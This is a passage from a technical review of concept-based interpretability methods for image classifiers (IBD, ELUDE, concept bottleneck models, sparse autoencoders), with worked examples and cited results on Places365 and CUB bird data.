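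They then reused the features from the 16-category explanation and fitted only new attribute weights and new class weights $V$ for each of the 14 classifiers. These features reproduced considerably more predictions than randomly chosen directions, but fewer than features fitted to each classifier separately. In another test, 64 features fitted to three of the classifiers explained the remaining classifiers about as well as 16 features fitted to all 14.

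So the features that help to distinguish a home from a workplace also help, to some extent, to distinguish a bedroom from a kitchen. But all 14 classifiers are parts of a single last layer that the network learned all at once, so they don't show whether the features would transfer to a classifier trained later, for a new purpose, on the same feature vector.

### Networks that predict attributes first

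If attributes explain an ordinary network only partly, one alternative is to build a network that uses them to classify. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a score for each attribute and then computes the class from those scores alone, so it should be the easiest kind of network for ELUDE to explain.

Ramaswamy and colleagues tried this with CUB, a dataset of photographs of 200 bird species with labels for attributes such as wing colour and bill shape. People's labels for 112 attributes reproduced 29.4% of the concept bottleneck model's predictions, compared with 26.6% for an ordinary ResNet18. With about 1,160 test photographs, a gap this small could be due to chance. The difference was clearer in the unlabelled features, since the surrogate needed eight to reproduce over 80% of the bottleneck model's predictions and 32 to do the same for the ordinary network. For a typical species,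 only two of the ten most important attributes in ELUDE's explanation were also among the ten with the largest weights in the bottleneck model.

They conclude that even a network designed for interpretability is far from fully interpretable. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026), a later audit of the same dataset, suggests that much of the shortfall comes from the labels. The best classifier trained to name the species from people's labels for each photograph was right 37.5% of the time. Each photograph had labels from one paid worker, and parts of the bird were often out of sight. ELUDE predicts a network's answer instead of the true species, so its 29.4% is not directly comparable with the 37.5%, but both depend on how well such labels identify a species. The 29.4% is therefore probably close to the most the labels could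 support.

Different labels for the same birds give a very different result. Most concept bottleneck models train on labels set by majority vote for each species, so all photographs of a species have the same labels. These agree with the labels for individual photographs only about 82% of the time. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) reports that a linear classifier can identify the species from the majority labels with 100% accuracy. Because these labels identify the species, an ELUDE surrogate that used them could match the network on nearly every photograph that the network classifies correctly, even if the network used no information about the bird's wings.

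### Leakage

The bottleneck models in the audit named over 70% of species correctly when trained on the majority labels, so their attribute scores must contain more information than the labels for each photograph do. Researchers call this leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) distinguishes concepts-task leakage, where an attribute's score contains more information about the class than the true attribute would give, from interconcept leakage, where the score contains extra information about other attributes. If the score for "red wing" is 0.71 for one species and 0.74 for another, the last layer can use the difference to separate them, although a reader would take both scores to mean "probably a red wing".

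Saralajew and colleagues traced where the extra information comes from. They trained networks only to predict attributes, then fitted a linear classifier to identify the species from the attribute scores. The classifier was right 72% of the time when each score could depend on the whole photograph, and 43% of the time when each score could depend only on a patch of 33 by 33 pixels, which is not far above the 37.5% from people's labels. Training the patch-based network to predict species as well as attributes raised the accuracy on species to 55%, but lowered the accuracy on attributes from 90.4% to 70.6%.

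Even a local score can be based on the wrong part of the bird. With majority labels, the patch-based network often used the head, which identifies the species well, to score attributes of the body, wings and tail. A scene classifier could similarly use the bed to score "pillow" if beds are easier to detect.

ELUDE's attribute part avoids this kind of leakage because its inputs are people's yes-or-no labels, so no information can pass from the network into $z$. Leakage in ELUDE can only go the other way, when the unlabelled features account for predictions that labelled attributes could account for. Newer models with two branches have the same problem, so findings about them are relevant.

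### Models with an attribute branch and a residual branch

Several models from 2025 and 2026 predict the class from attribute scores plus extra unlabelled values. Unlike ELUDE, some train the network this way from the start, and others make the unlabelled part reconstruct features instead of predictions. Their experiments covered birds, other animals, faces, digits and everyday objects, and none used Places365.

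Adding unlabelled values helps when the attributes alone are insufficient. Marcou and colleagues cut the attributes of an animal dataset from 85 to 9. A model using only those nine identified the animal in about 68% of photographs, and adding 20 unlabelled values raised this to about 92%.

A model that also has unlabelled values may stop relying on the attributes. Marcou and colleagues tested this by replacing the model's attribute scores with the true values and measuring whether its accuracy improved. On bird photographs with 22 attributes, accuracy improved when the model had 20 unlabelled values. With 500 unlabelled values and ordinary training, it barely changed. The model's attribute scores were still accurate, but it had learned to identify the species without them. Adding a training term that penalizes mistakes the model makes when given the correct attribute values made the corrections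 improve accuracy again, even with 500 unlabelled values.

Debot and Marra (2025) measured this dependence directly in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*. They switched off the unlabelled branch by replacing its values with ones that don't depend on the photograph, then counted how many predictions stayed the same. This is much like removing the residual from every class in IBD. ELUDE's attribute-only percentages are roughly equivalent, except that ELUDE fits the attributes independently of the second branch.

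Models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on the unlabelled branch, even in a task where the attributes were sufficient. The task was to add two handwritten digits, and the attributes were the digits' values. A penalty for relying on the branch prevented this when the attribute part was flexible enough to do the addition. On photographs of faces, a linear model reached 84.75% accuracy with the penalty and 84.94% without it, so most of the original reliance was unnecessary. This supports ELUDE's choice to fit the attributes first, because a model that is free to use both branches may put information in the unlabelled one even when it doesn't need to.

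*Concept-SAE* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same order as ELUDE, but to rebuild a network's features rather than reproduce its predictions. It trains a part that reads labelled attributes from the features and rebuilds the features from them, freezes that part, and then adds 36 unlabelled "free tokens" to rebuild what is missing. On photographs of faces, the attribute part rebuilt the face better than the background, as it should if it had learned only facial attributes. In the three ResNet18 layers tested, the error on the background was about 1.4 times that on the face. In an alternative without direct supervision of where attributes are, the two errors were about equal.

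*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that leakage is necessary whenever the labelled attributes are incomplete, because a model without leakage must then be inaccurate. In this view, leakage is benign if the unlabelled values supply what the attributes lack and the information about each attribute stays where a user can change it.

The evidence comes from a bird classifier with 22 attributes and 500 unlabelled values, trained with a strong version of the penalty that Marcou and colleagues later adopted. It predicted the species correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 47.6% for a model without leakage, and predicted the attributes about equally well. Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the two models' five largest weights for each species. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, close to the 4.5 shared by two training runs of the model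 without leakage. Without the penalty, only 2.0 were the same.

The agreement shows that the attributes stayed at the top of each list, but five weights out of 522 are little evidence about the other 517. The jump in accuracy from 47.6% to 73.3% must come from the unlabelled values, which no one can interpret. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a model without leakage can't fully explain its answers either when attributes are missing. That is a fair defence of such models as tools, but it doesn't make the unlabelled part easier to understand. ELUDE warns against calling a model interpretable just because it has few unlabelled features.

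### What newer models do on Places365

Newer work on Places365 mostly leaves out the residual branch and relies on large vocabularies of named attributes. *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) lists an accuracy of 50.60% for a "label-free" bottleneck model. This model gets its attribute scores from CLIP, which was trained on images and text, so nobody has to label photographs. Its accuracy is close to the 53.3% of the VGG-16 that Bau and colleagues studied, so named attributes might now seem nearly enough to classify scenes.

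*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (November 2026) describes retraining bottleneck models after shuffling the attribute labels among the photographs, so that a photograph of a frog might get the attributes of a lorry. The labels then contain no information about the photograph, and a model that relies on what its attributes mean should do no better than chance. The label-free model did far better than chance on small photographs of everyday objects, because its last layer predicts the class from the exact values of the attribute scores. Until the same test has been run on Places365, we can't tell whether the 50.60% there is due to the named attributes.

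*Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* reports the highest reproduction rate on Places365. A language model generates 25 attribute names for each class, and CLIP estimates where each attribute appears in photographs of that class. The method then learns one direction per name so that the directions together rebuild the feature map of a frozen ResNet50. The network's last layer, applied to the rebuilt features, gives the original predictions 100% of the time across 364 classes.

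This is a much easier test than ELUDE's. The method works on one class at a time, so the network would usually still answer "bedroom" if the rebuilt features only resembled those of an average bedroom. The method also calculates the amount of each attribute in a new photograph from the network's own features, whereas ELUDE uses what people saw in the picture. Three other methods with unnamed directions reproduced between 94.7% and 99.5% of predictions in the same test, so a high reproduction rate is little evidence that the names are right.

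## Finding directions first and naming them afterwards

IBD and ELUDE both start from a list of labelled attributes and put whatever those attributes don't explain into a residual or a few unlabelled features. An algorithm can instead look for directions in the network's features first, without using labels, and researchers then check which labelled attribute, if any, each direction matches. A direction without a match stays in the explanation, and researchers can look at the image patches that activate it to work out what those patches have in common.

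### From principal components to sparse detectors

The oldest method of this kind is principal component analysis (PCA). It finds the direction along which the feature vectors vary most, then the direction of greatest variation at right angles to the first, and so on. Large variation often has several causes. In photographs of places, the first direction might separate indoors from outdoors and so combine sky, trees, walls and ceilings. Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) tends to find more specific directions, but when set to find 512 directions in a ResNet18, it returns the network's 512 units.

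*Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations* (Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas, 2023) starts from the observation that a small patch of a photograph shows only a few things. A patch of a red car, for example, is not also a plane or the sky. If the attribute detectors are good, only a few should therefore fire on any one patch, and this can serve as a training objective that needs no labels. The method searches for 512 directions at right angles to each other, each with a threshold. This amounts to rotating the feature space, starting from the network's own units.

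If $y_i$ is the output of detector $i$ for a patch, between 0 and 1, its share of the total output is $q_i = y_i / \sum_j y_j$. The main training term is the entropy of these shares:

$$-\sum_i q_i \log_2 q_i$$

This term is 1 if two detectors respond equally to the patch and 0 if only one responds. It is also 0 if one detector outputs 0.1 and the rest output 0, even though no detector has really fired. A second term, $-\sum_i q_i \log_2 y_i$, penalizes such weak responses. It is 3.3 when the only output is 0.1 but 0.15 when the only output is 0.9, so training pushes the strongest detector towards 1. A third term penalizes detectors that hardly ever fire, because otherwise a single detector could respond to every patch.

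The team then named the directions by network dissection, using their intersection over union (IoU) with Broden attributes. In a ResNet18 trained on Places365, the IoU scores of the 512 directions add up to 60.9, compared with 34.6 for the 512 units. If each attribute is counted only once, by its highest score, the totals are 28.4 and 18.7. Several directions often got the same name, and the sparsity term makes such directions respond to different patches. IBD can't represent these differences because it has only one direction per attribute, but the repetition leaves fewer directions for other attributes.

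Directions at right angles suit attributes that are independent, such as "car" and "red", or that exclude each other, such as "car" and "sky", but not attributes that appear together, such as "car" and "wheel".

### Reading an attribute and writing it

The later method of Doumanoglou and colleagues (2025), revised in 2026, drops the right angles and gives every attribute the pair of directions mentioned in the discussion of IBD: a decoding direction, which reads the attribute from the features, and an encoding direction, which writes it into them. The method assumes that every feature vector has the form

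$$x_p = \sum_i \alpha_{p,i}\, e_i + \sum_j \beta_{p,j}\, d_j + c$$

where $\alpha_{p,i}$ is the amount of attribute $i$ in patch $p$ and $e_i$ is its writing direction. The $d_j$ are distractors, which are patterns unrelated to any attribute, and $c$ is a constant. A good reading direction $v_i$ has a dot product of 1 with its own writing direction and 0 with all the other writing directions and distractors. The product $v_i^\top x_p$ then equals $\alpha_{p,i}$ plus a constant.

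In the earlier example of a bed in bright light, the bed's writing direction is (1, 0), its reading direction is (1, −1), and the light is a distractor with direction (1, 1).

The writing direction has to be estimated from the reader's output $z_{p,i} = v_i^\top x_p$:

$$\hat e_i = \frac{\text{cov}[x_p,\, z_{p,i}]}{\text{var}[z_{p,i}]}$$

For example, four patches combine a bed amount of 0 or 2 with a light amount of 0 or 2. Their feature vectors are (0, 0), (2, 2), (2, 0) and (4, 2), and the reader outputs 0, 0, 2 and 2. The output has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 1 with the first unit and 0 with the second, so the estimate is (1, 0), which is correct.

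The estimate goes wrong when attributes exclude each other. Suppose a bed raises only the first unit and a window only the second, and the four patches are (4, 0), (6, 0), (0, 4) and (0, 6). Because no patch shows both, the formula gives (1, −0.93) for "bed", as if adding a bed removed a window. Doumanoglou and colleagues therefore use only patches on which the attribute's own detector fires. With just the two bed patches, the estimate is (1, 0) again. This does not fix the estimate for objects that vary together, such as beds and pillows.

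On artificial data that followed the model exactly, with three attributes and two distractors, the method recovered the true directions without labels. A real network has no known true directions to compare with, so the team altered photographs to increase a reader's output and recorded which way the features moved. They tested 100 pairs from the ResNet18, chosen at random from those whose reader matched a Broden attribute. In about 90% of them, the features moved in a direction within roughly 46° of the estimated writing direction. This is good agreement, since unrelated directions in 512 dimensions are usually close to 90° apart. However, the altered pictures no longer look like ordinary photographs.

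The distinction between reading and writing directions mattered in a test on a small network that recognized chess pieces. Half of its training images of rooks had the word "rook" in a corner, and it learned to call every image with that word a rook. Its accuracy on images with the word was 34%, about the same as guessing among three pieces. Accuracy rose to 65% when the team detected the word with the reading direction and subtracted it along the writing direction, but subtracting along the reading direction made no difference. The dataset has only 210 images, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain.

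They also edited the features of one Places365 photograph, which the ResNet18 classified as a driveway with 69% confidence. Removing "road" lowered this to 30.5%, and replacing it with "building" changed the prediction to an apartment building, with 22% confidence. In a separate edit, they replaced the building with an aeroplane, and the network predicted a runway with 57% confidence. The changes are sensible, but one photograph can't show how often such edits work.

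### Tying the directions to the network's predictions

Sparsity alone doesn't guarantee that the network uses the directions, so Doumanoglou and colleagues add a training term based on the idea that the network's prediction should be uncertain if the information about every attribute is ambiguous.

A detector's output is most ambiguous when $v_i^\top x_p$ equals its threshold $t_i$. The method moves each patch's feature vector so that all the detectors reach their thresholds at once, and the rest of the network classifies the result. Training then adjusts the directions to spread the probabilities as evenly as possible over the classes. In one version, the features may move in any direction. The second version, used for the results below, allows movement only along the writing directions, which ties these to the network's predictions as well.

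During training the features usually move only part of the way, between 10% and 50%, because the team found that this worked better.

### From directions to a score

The same ambiguous point serves as a baseline for explaining a photograph. The method moves the photograph's features to the point where every detector is at its threshold and sets any negative values to zero, since this layer never produces them. It then explains how the photograph's class score, $h_k(a)$, differs from the baseline's score, $h_k(a_0)$:

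$$h_k(a) - h_k(a_0) = \sum_i (w_k^\top e_i)\, m_i - \sum_i (w_k^\top e_i)\, m_i^0 + \text{correction} + \text{residual}$$

Here $m_i$ is how far reader $i$ is above its threshold, averaged over the photograph, and $m_i^0$ is the same quantity for the baseline. The factor $w_k^\top e_i$ is how much the class score rises per unit of the attribute. An absent attribute can also contribute positively, because a negative amount times a negative factor is positive.

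A made-up layer with two units shows where the correction comes from. The writing directions are (1, 0) for "bed" and (0, 1) for "pillow", and the bedroom weights are (3, 1). The reading direction for "bed" is (1, 0), but the one for "pillow" is (0.2, 1), so it also picks up a little of "bed". Both thresholds are 1, so the baseline is (1, 0.8) and its score is 3.8.

A photograph with features (3, 2) has a score of 11, which leaves a difference of 7.2 to explain. The bed reader is 2 above its threshold and contributes 3 × 2 = 6. The pillow reader outputs 0.6 + 2 = 2.6, which is 1.6 above its threshold, and contributes 1.6. These add up to 7.6, and the correction of −0.4 removes what the pillow reader picked up from the bed, bringing the total to 7.2. The baseline's own contribution is zero because neither of its values was negative, and the residual is also zero.

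This method splits the features, whereas IBD splits the class weights. IBD chooses a short list of attributes for each class and fits their coefficients, so the same bed in the same photograph can be an attribute for one class and part of the residual for another. In this method, the amounts $m_i$ are the same for all 365 classes, and only the factor $w_k^\top e_i$ changes. This makes classes easy to compare, because subtracting the explanation for "hotel room" from the one for "bedroom" gives each attribute's contribution to the choice between them. The factors can also be negative, so evidence against a class doesn't end up in the residual as it does in IBD.

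Doumanoglou and colleagues report the residual for one photograph of a baseball field. The photograph's class score was 19.7 and the baseline's was 0.0003. The residual was 0.28, or 1.4% of the difference between the two scores. IBD's two illustrated photographs had residuals of over 40%, so this looks like a large improvement.

However, the 1.4% is weak evidence about attributes, because the explanation used 512 directions for 512 units. If the directions are independent, only one feature vector puts every detector at its threshold, just as only (1, 0.8) did in the example. The photograph and its baseline then both move to that point, so the residual, which measures how far apart they end up, must be zero. As with IBD's class vectors, any 512 independent directions would give the same result, whatever their names. The remaining 0.28 presumably comes from directions that nearly coincide,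 or from numerical approximation. Of the 512 directions, 105 had no name, but their contributions still counted as explained.

The correction can also change the explanation. In the baseball photograph, it reversed the sign of the contributions from sky, wall, train and several others. The paper lists the absence of a train among the strongest evidence for "baseball field", although the train reader's output hardly differed between the photograph and the baseline. Unless two directions are named "train", nearly all of that contribution must come from the correction.

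### Matches with labelled attributes

The table compares three sets of 512 directions in the same ResNet18, all named using network dissection's usual cut-off. Precision is the share of a detector's patches that show the attribute it is named after, averaged over detectors.

| Directions | With a name | Different names | Patches covered | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal components | 180 | 63 | 77% | 0.25 |
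| The network's units | 414 | 204 | 49% | 0.69 |
| Direction pairs | 407 | 269 | 86% | 0.81 |

The direction pairs repeat names less often than the units do and fit their names more precisely, though they do not have more names. So the units aren't the best set of directions for matching words, even though they match far better than random rotations of the same features.

The difference in coverage is less informative, because a unit counts as active only above a threshold that 0.5% of locations exceed, whereas the direction pairs' training rewards having at least one detector fire on every patch. A looser threshold would raise the units' 49% coverage. In the same study, directions trained from labels with IBD's method covered 95%.

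The unlabelled detectors are precise, but they miss most of the patches that show their attribute. Doumanoglou and colleagues trained labelled detectors for the same 269 names and compared the two sets. Precision was similar, at 0.84 for the labelled detectors and 0.81 for the unlabelled ones, but the labelled detectors found 60% of the patches that showed their attribute and the unlabelled ones only 20%. The unlabelled share rose to 35% when the team pooled directions with the same name, for example by counting a patch as "bed" if any "bed" direction fired. A single direction called "bed" is therefore more like a detector for some beds, and a low contribution from it doesn't mean that beds mattered little.

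### Names that restate the class

Of the 414 named units, 269 (65%) have scene names, as do 236 (58%) of the 407 named directions. A scene name, such as "bathroom" or "highway", is the kind of answer from the classifier that the explanation is supposed to account for.

In the baseball photograph, the attributes that raised the score most were the scenes "batter's box" and "baseball stadium". These suggest that the network predicted a baseball field because the picture looks like a place for baseball, but they don't show whether it relied on the grass, the dirt, the white lines or the players. Scene names can be informative, since a "forest road" direction that lowers the score identifies another place the network might have predicted, but they don't name anything a person could point to in the picture.

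Scene names are common partly because the directions come from the last feature map, which is one step away from the class scores, so its features should separate scenes well. Broden also applies each scene label to the whole image, so a direction can match "bathroom" by responding to the tiles, the sink or the bath in a photograph of a bathroom.

When scene names are excluded, 145 units and 171 direction pairs still have a name. The units represent 69 different attributes, including 43 objects, and the direction pairs represent 104, including 66 objects. The advantage of the direction pairs is therefore larger for the attributes that matter here, but only a third of the 512 pairs have a name that isn't a scene.

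### Interpretability against influence

Doumanoglou and colleagues used RCAV to measure how much the directions affect predictions. RCAV takes a step along a direction and records how consistently each class's probability rises or falls. They rescaled its scores to lie between −1 and 1 and averaged their absolute values over all directions and classes. The average was 0.74 for the principal components, 0.69 for the units and 0.63 for the direction pairs, which is the reverse of their order for precision.

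The paper suggests that a direction that mixes many things affects more classes than a direction for something specific. A low average could then be a good sign, since a direction for batter's boxes shouldn't change the probability of "kitchen". RCAV's score also doesn't measure how large each change is, so the direction pairs could have stronger effects on fewer classes. The trade-off doesn't hold in a VGG16 trained to recognize objects, where the direction pairs scored 0.90 and the principal components 0.86.

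There is also little evidence that aligning ambiguous features with uncertain predictions made the directions more influential in the scene classifier. Of the 448 directions, 291 had a statistically significant effect on at least one class without the alignment term, and about 300 did with it. The number of direction-class pairs with a significant effect fell from 2,104 to below 1,900. In EfficientNet, an object classifier, however, the number of directions with a significant effect rose from 93 to 673.

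The counts for the scene classifier may not be far above chance. The test compared each direction with 100 random ones, and after the correction for multiple testing, a direction passed only if none of the 100 had as strong an effect. A meaningless direction would pass about once in 101 tests. The 448 directions and 365 classes form 163,520 pairs, so about 1,600 pairs could be significant by chance.

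### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders, which researchers first applied to language models, also learn a reading and a writing direction for each pattern, but they do so by rebuilding the features. For a feature vector $x$, an autoencoder calculates

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}(R(x - b) + g), \qquad \hat x = S f(x) + b$$

The rows of $R$ are the reading directions, the columns of $S$ are the writing directions, and $b$ and $g$ are learned constants. ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training brings $\hat x$ close to $x$ while penalizing the sum of the values in $f(x)$, so that only a few are above zero for any patch.

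Sparse autoencoders usually learn far more directions than there are units, often tens of thousands, because a network may represent more attributes than it has units by letting their directions overlap. Doumanoglou and colleagues train their direction pairs using the network's predictions, without trying to rebuild the features, and their experiments never used more directions than units. They leave a comparison with sparse autoencoders to future work.

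The two studies below tested autoencoders on CLIP and on DINOv2, a general-purpose network trained on images without text. Neither network is a scene classifier, so the results indicate how the technique behaves, but not what a Places365 network has learned.

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) looked at the patches that activated each learned feature most. One feature in CLIP responded to views of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana Beach, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. The closest feature they found in DINOv2 also responded to the Brazilian pictures, but it responded most strongly to lamps. They conclude that learning from text gave CLIP cultural knowledge that DINOv2 lacks. A handful of pictures can suggest such a difference, but it isn't enough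 to measure how reliably a feature detects Brazil.

They also changed features to test what these do. The procedure calculates $f(x)$, changes one of its values to get $f'$, and rebuilds the features. It then adds back the error, $x - \hat x$, that the autoencoder made on the original patch, so that the result differs from the original only because of the edit. This simplifies to

$$x' = x + S(f' - f(x))$$

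which is a step along the writing direction of the changed feature. The rest of the model then makes a new prediction from $x'$. Stevens and colleagues report that suppressing features for a bird's markings changed the predicted species as expected. In a model that labels the regions of a picture, they could suppress "sand" or "grass" and leave everything else as it was. Adding back the error is sensible, but it also restores anything about sand that the autoencoder failed to capture. If suppressing "sand" had no effect, this leftover information could be the reason.

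A feature whose top patches show sand may still miss most sand. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) compared features with human-labelled attributes. Earlier work found that one attribute can be split over several features, that a general feature can have gaps filled by more specific ones, and that attributes that often occur together can merge into one feature. To allow for splitting, their method matches each attribute to a group of features. It first picks the feature that best fits the attribute's images, then repeatedly adds the one that best fits the images not yet covered, until another feature no longer improves the match.

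Suppose 100 photographs show beds. One feature is active on 60 of them, a second is active on another 30, and neither is active on any other photographs. The score, F1, combines precision with the share of bed photographs found, and is 0.75 for the first feature alone and 0.95 for both together. Groups of features consistently matched the attributes better than single features did. Similarly, combining directions with the same name found more patches in the Places365 network.

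The method counts a group of features as active if any one of them is active. This works when the features cover different kinds of the same thing, such as double beds and bunk beds. It doesn't work for the paper's own example, in which "striped belly" is split into one feature for stripes and one for bellies, because the group would also be active on plain bellies and striped wings.

A good match can still be a coincidence, especially with thousands of features to choose from. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtracted the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size. They also made pairs of synthetic images that differ in a single attribute, such as a bird with a plain or a striped belly, and checked whether the matched features switched on or off with the attribute. Of the measures they tried, only their matching score and this test reliably distinguished trained autoencoders from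 untrained ones.

Autoencoders with more features matched the labels better but tended to respond less reliably when the attribute changed. Medium-sized ones offered the best compromise. The names given to the direction pairs on Places365 have passed only the matching test, so it is still unknown whether a "bed" direction there would switch off if someone removed the bed from the photograph.

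## What the explanations say about particular scenes

These explanations usually give a short list of attributes for one scene, such as "seat, stage, piano" for an auditorium. Such a list can suggest four different claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence. For example, doors are typical of corridors if most photographs of corridors show them, which anyone can check by counting labels, without a network. They are detectable if a simple classifier can find them from the network's features. The network uses them if changing the doors, in the photograph or in the features, changes its score for "corridor". They are needed if the network stops predicting "corridor" when they are removed.

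A network must use any attribute it needs, but otherwise one claim about an attribute can be true when another is false. When Mu and Andreas pasted an igloo into a photograph of a corridor, the prediction changed to "clean room", so the network used something about igloos, although they are hardly typical of clean rooms. An exit sign may be typical of corridors but too small to leave a trace in a 7 by 7 feature map. Doumanoglou and colleagues point out that detecting an attribute shows where it appears in a picture but not which classes, if any, depend on it.

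### Two lists for each of six scenes

The table shows the attributes from the six scenes on which Ramaswamy and colleagues compared IBD with ELUDE, sorted by which method listed them.

| Scene | In both lists | Only in IBD's list | Only in ELUDE's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie theatre | silver screen, stage, seat | television stand, barrels, TV monitor | microphone, windowpane, curtain |
| Auditorium | stage, seat | silver screen, barrels, stalls, grandstand | painting, piano, spotlight, cabinet |
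| Jail cell | grille door | cage, toilet, vent, ticket window, water tank | bar, painting, sink, bed, sky |
| Science museum | case | wing, drawing, skeleton, video player, bell | pedestal, step, windowpane, ceiling, sky |
| Indoor booth | pedestal | poster, partition, sales booth, silver screen, jacket | podium, briefcase, spotlight, windowpane, person |
| Embassy | none | streetlight, windows, balcony, curb, mosque, slats | building, stairway, box, board, hedge, floor |

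IBD's lists rest on the network's weights, and ELUDE's rest on fitted correlations between people's labels and the network's predictions.

The two methods are therefore prone to different mistakes. IBD can list objects that aren't in the scene. It may list barrels for a cinema because the barrel direction responds to rows of rounded seat backs, or because that direction is a poor detector that happens to fit the class vector. ELUDE can't make this mistake, because it uses barrel labels made by people. However, it can list objects that often appear in photographs of a scene even if the network doesn't detect them. For example, a microphone covers so few pixels that the features may contain nothing about it, but the surrogate can still use its label.

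An attribute on both lists is less likely to be a look-alike or a mere companion. Screens and seats are on both lists for movie theatres, which is good evidence that they are typical of the scenes the network labels as movie theatres and can be detected in its features. This also suggests that the network uses them, but neither method made any changes to test that. As the wine cellar example showed, a class can have a positive coefficient for an attribute that doesn't affect its score.

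Counting shared names can understate how well the lists agree. The embassy lists share no names, but both would suit a photograph of a building taken from the pavement. One consists mostly of parts of a façade and things in the street, and the other starts with the building itself. For the jail cell, "cage", "grille door" and "bar" probably all refer to metal bars.

The lists are less useful for telling similar scenes apart. Four of IBD's six attributes for movie theatres (silver screen, stage, barrels and seat) are also among its six for auditoriums. ELUDE's lists for these two scenes share only "stage" and "seat", and the piano and the spotlight help to distinguish an auditorium. Explaining why the network chose "auditorium" over "movie theatre" would require the difference between the two sets of coefficients, which a list of names leaves out.

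### Attributes that count against a scene

Some of ELUDE's attributes lower a scene's score. This is almost certainly true of sky for jail cells and science museums, and of floor for embassies. The sign matters because a reader who sees only an attribute's name could infer the opposite of what the surrogate learned. For example, a bed could count towards "jail cell" because cells have beds, or against it because most photographs with beds show bedrooms.

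The explanation for the 16 broader categories has clearer examples. Sky lowers the surrogate's scores for indoor sports and leisure, indoor cultural places and indoor transport, and a bed lowers its score for workplaces. The workplace explanation uses only sky, tree, bed and building. It makes more sense as a way of ruling out other places than as a list of what is typical of workplaces, since a room with a desk and a bed is more likely to be a bedroom than an office.

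IBD can't express this because it forbids negative coefficients. But a negative weight in ELUDE doesn't show that the network lowers its workplace score when a bed appears. The software that Ramaswamy and colleagues used for this fit treats each category as a separate yes-or-no question, and a "no" can result from a rise in another category's score.

Suppose a network's score for "gym" is always 1, and its score for "beach" is 3 if there is sky and 0 if there isn't. It predicts "beach" for every photograph with sky and "gym" for the rest. A surrogate trained to predict whether the network outputs "gym" will give sky a large negative weight, although the gym score doesn't depend on sky. ELUDE's negative weights therefore support the claim that sky is atypical of photographs the network calls gyms. To find out whether sky lowers the gym score itself, one has to examine the network's weights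 for gym or change the amount of sky in the photographs.

### Networks with the same answer and different lists

Zhou and colleagues used IBD to compare how four networks trained on the same places represent a class. For "shoe shop", all four class weight vectors include "shoe". VGG16's vector also has large coefficients for "boot" and "price tag", while AlexNet's has "glass" and "check-in desk".

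This comparison uses only the weights. It supports the claim that shoes are detectable in all four networks and that the class vector points partly along the shoe direction in each. It is weaker evidence that AlexNet and VGG16 recognize shoe shops differently. Each network has its own attribute directions, and AlexNet's detectors were the least accurate of the four. If two directions fit the class vector almost equally well, a small change in training could determine which one IBD selects. "Check-in desk" might be the closest match for a shop counter. Training the directions twice for the same network and measuring how much the list changes would be a useful control.

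Zhou and colleagues also show a group of ResNet18 classes whose explanations all include "cliff", with different coefficients. An attribute that several classes share, like the pillow in bedrooms and hotel rooms, may do little to distinguish them.

VGG16 correctly recognized a crosswalk in one photograph and a market in another, but "airplane" made one of the largest contributions to the first answer and "sofa" made a large contribution to the second. ResNet18 gave the same answers with more relevant attributes. Zhou and colleagues suggest that VGG16 may sometimes be right for the wrong reasons.

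The classifier may also be right for good reasons that the explanation mislabels. Aeroplanes often stand on tarmac with painted lines, and each location in the last feature map takes in much of its surroundings. A direction trained to detect aeroplanes could therefore respond partly to painted tarmac, which is sensible evidence for a crosswalk. Because IBD drops the detectors' thresholds, the explanation might include "aeroplane" even when the score was too low for the detector to report one.

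These contributions come from the gradient of VGG16's score, without any change to the photograph or the features. They support the claim that the crosswalk score rises along a direction named "airplane", but they don't show that VGG16 uses aeroplanes to recognize crosswalks. An easy first check would be to apply the detector, with its threshold, to many photographs of crosswalks. Painting over the white lines would be a better test, because the "airplane" contribution should then fall if it comes from the tarmac.

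### A card table with two wrong answers

In another photograph, playing cards cover a table, and the correct label is "recreation room". ResNet18 predicted "art school", with "hand", "paper" and "drawing" as the largest contributions. VGG16 predicted "cafeteria", with "table", "chair" and "map". Zhou and colleagues say both networks erred because they treated the cards as drawings or maps.

This is plausible, but the two lists may describe much the same features. Cards, drawings and maps are all flat, printed and made of paper. If no labelled direction matches playing cards well, IBD must assign their contribution to the closest ones or leave it in the residual. ResNet18 and VGG16 could then have detected the cards equally well, and the difference between "paper" and "map" would come from the attribute detectors.

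The lists also explain only the winning class, but explaining the mistake requires knowing why "recreation room" lost. Perhaps its weight vector mostly reflects pool tables, in which case a network could have recognized every card on the table and still got the scene wrong. For ResNet18, this would be easy to investigate by subtracting the weight vector for "recreation room" from the one for "art school" and decomposing the difference.

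The example supports the claim that something resembling paper or a map is detectable in the features and adds to the score of the wrong class. Editing the photograph to clear the table and running the networks again would help to show whether the error depends on the cards.

### Influence diagrams

Doumanoglou and colleagues (2025; journal version 2026) tested their directions by changing the network's features. They drew influence diagrams for several Places365 classes, including corridor, reception, waiting room, castle, fast-food restaurant and train station platform. Each diagram shows up to ten attributes that almost always raise or lower the probability of the class.

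The test is RCAV, with a step of size 5 along an attribute's writing direction. The step is the same at all 49 locations, as if the attribute had appeared everywhere in the picture. An attribute qualifies for the diagram if its score is above 0.99 or below −0.99. Scores run from −1 (the step never raises the probability) to 1 (it always does), so a score of 0.99 means that the probability didn't fall in 99.5% of the photographs.

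In the last feature map, a step of size $\alpha$ along the writing direction $e_i$ changes the score for class $k$ by the same amount in every photograph:

$$\Delta_k = \alpha\, w_k^\top e_i$$

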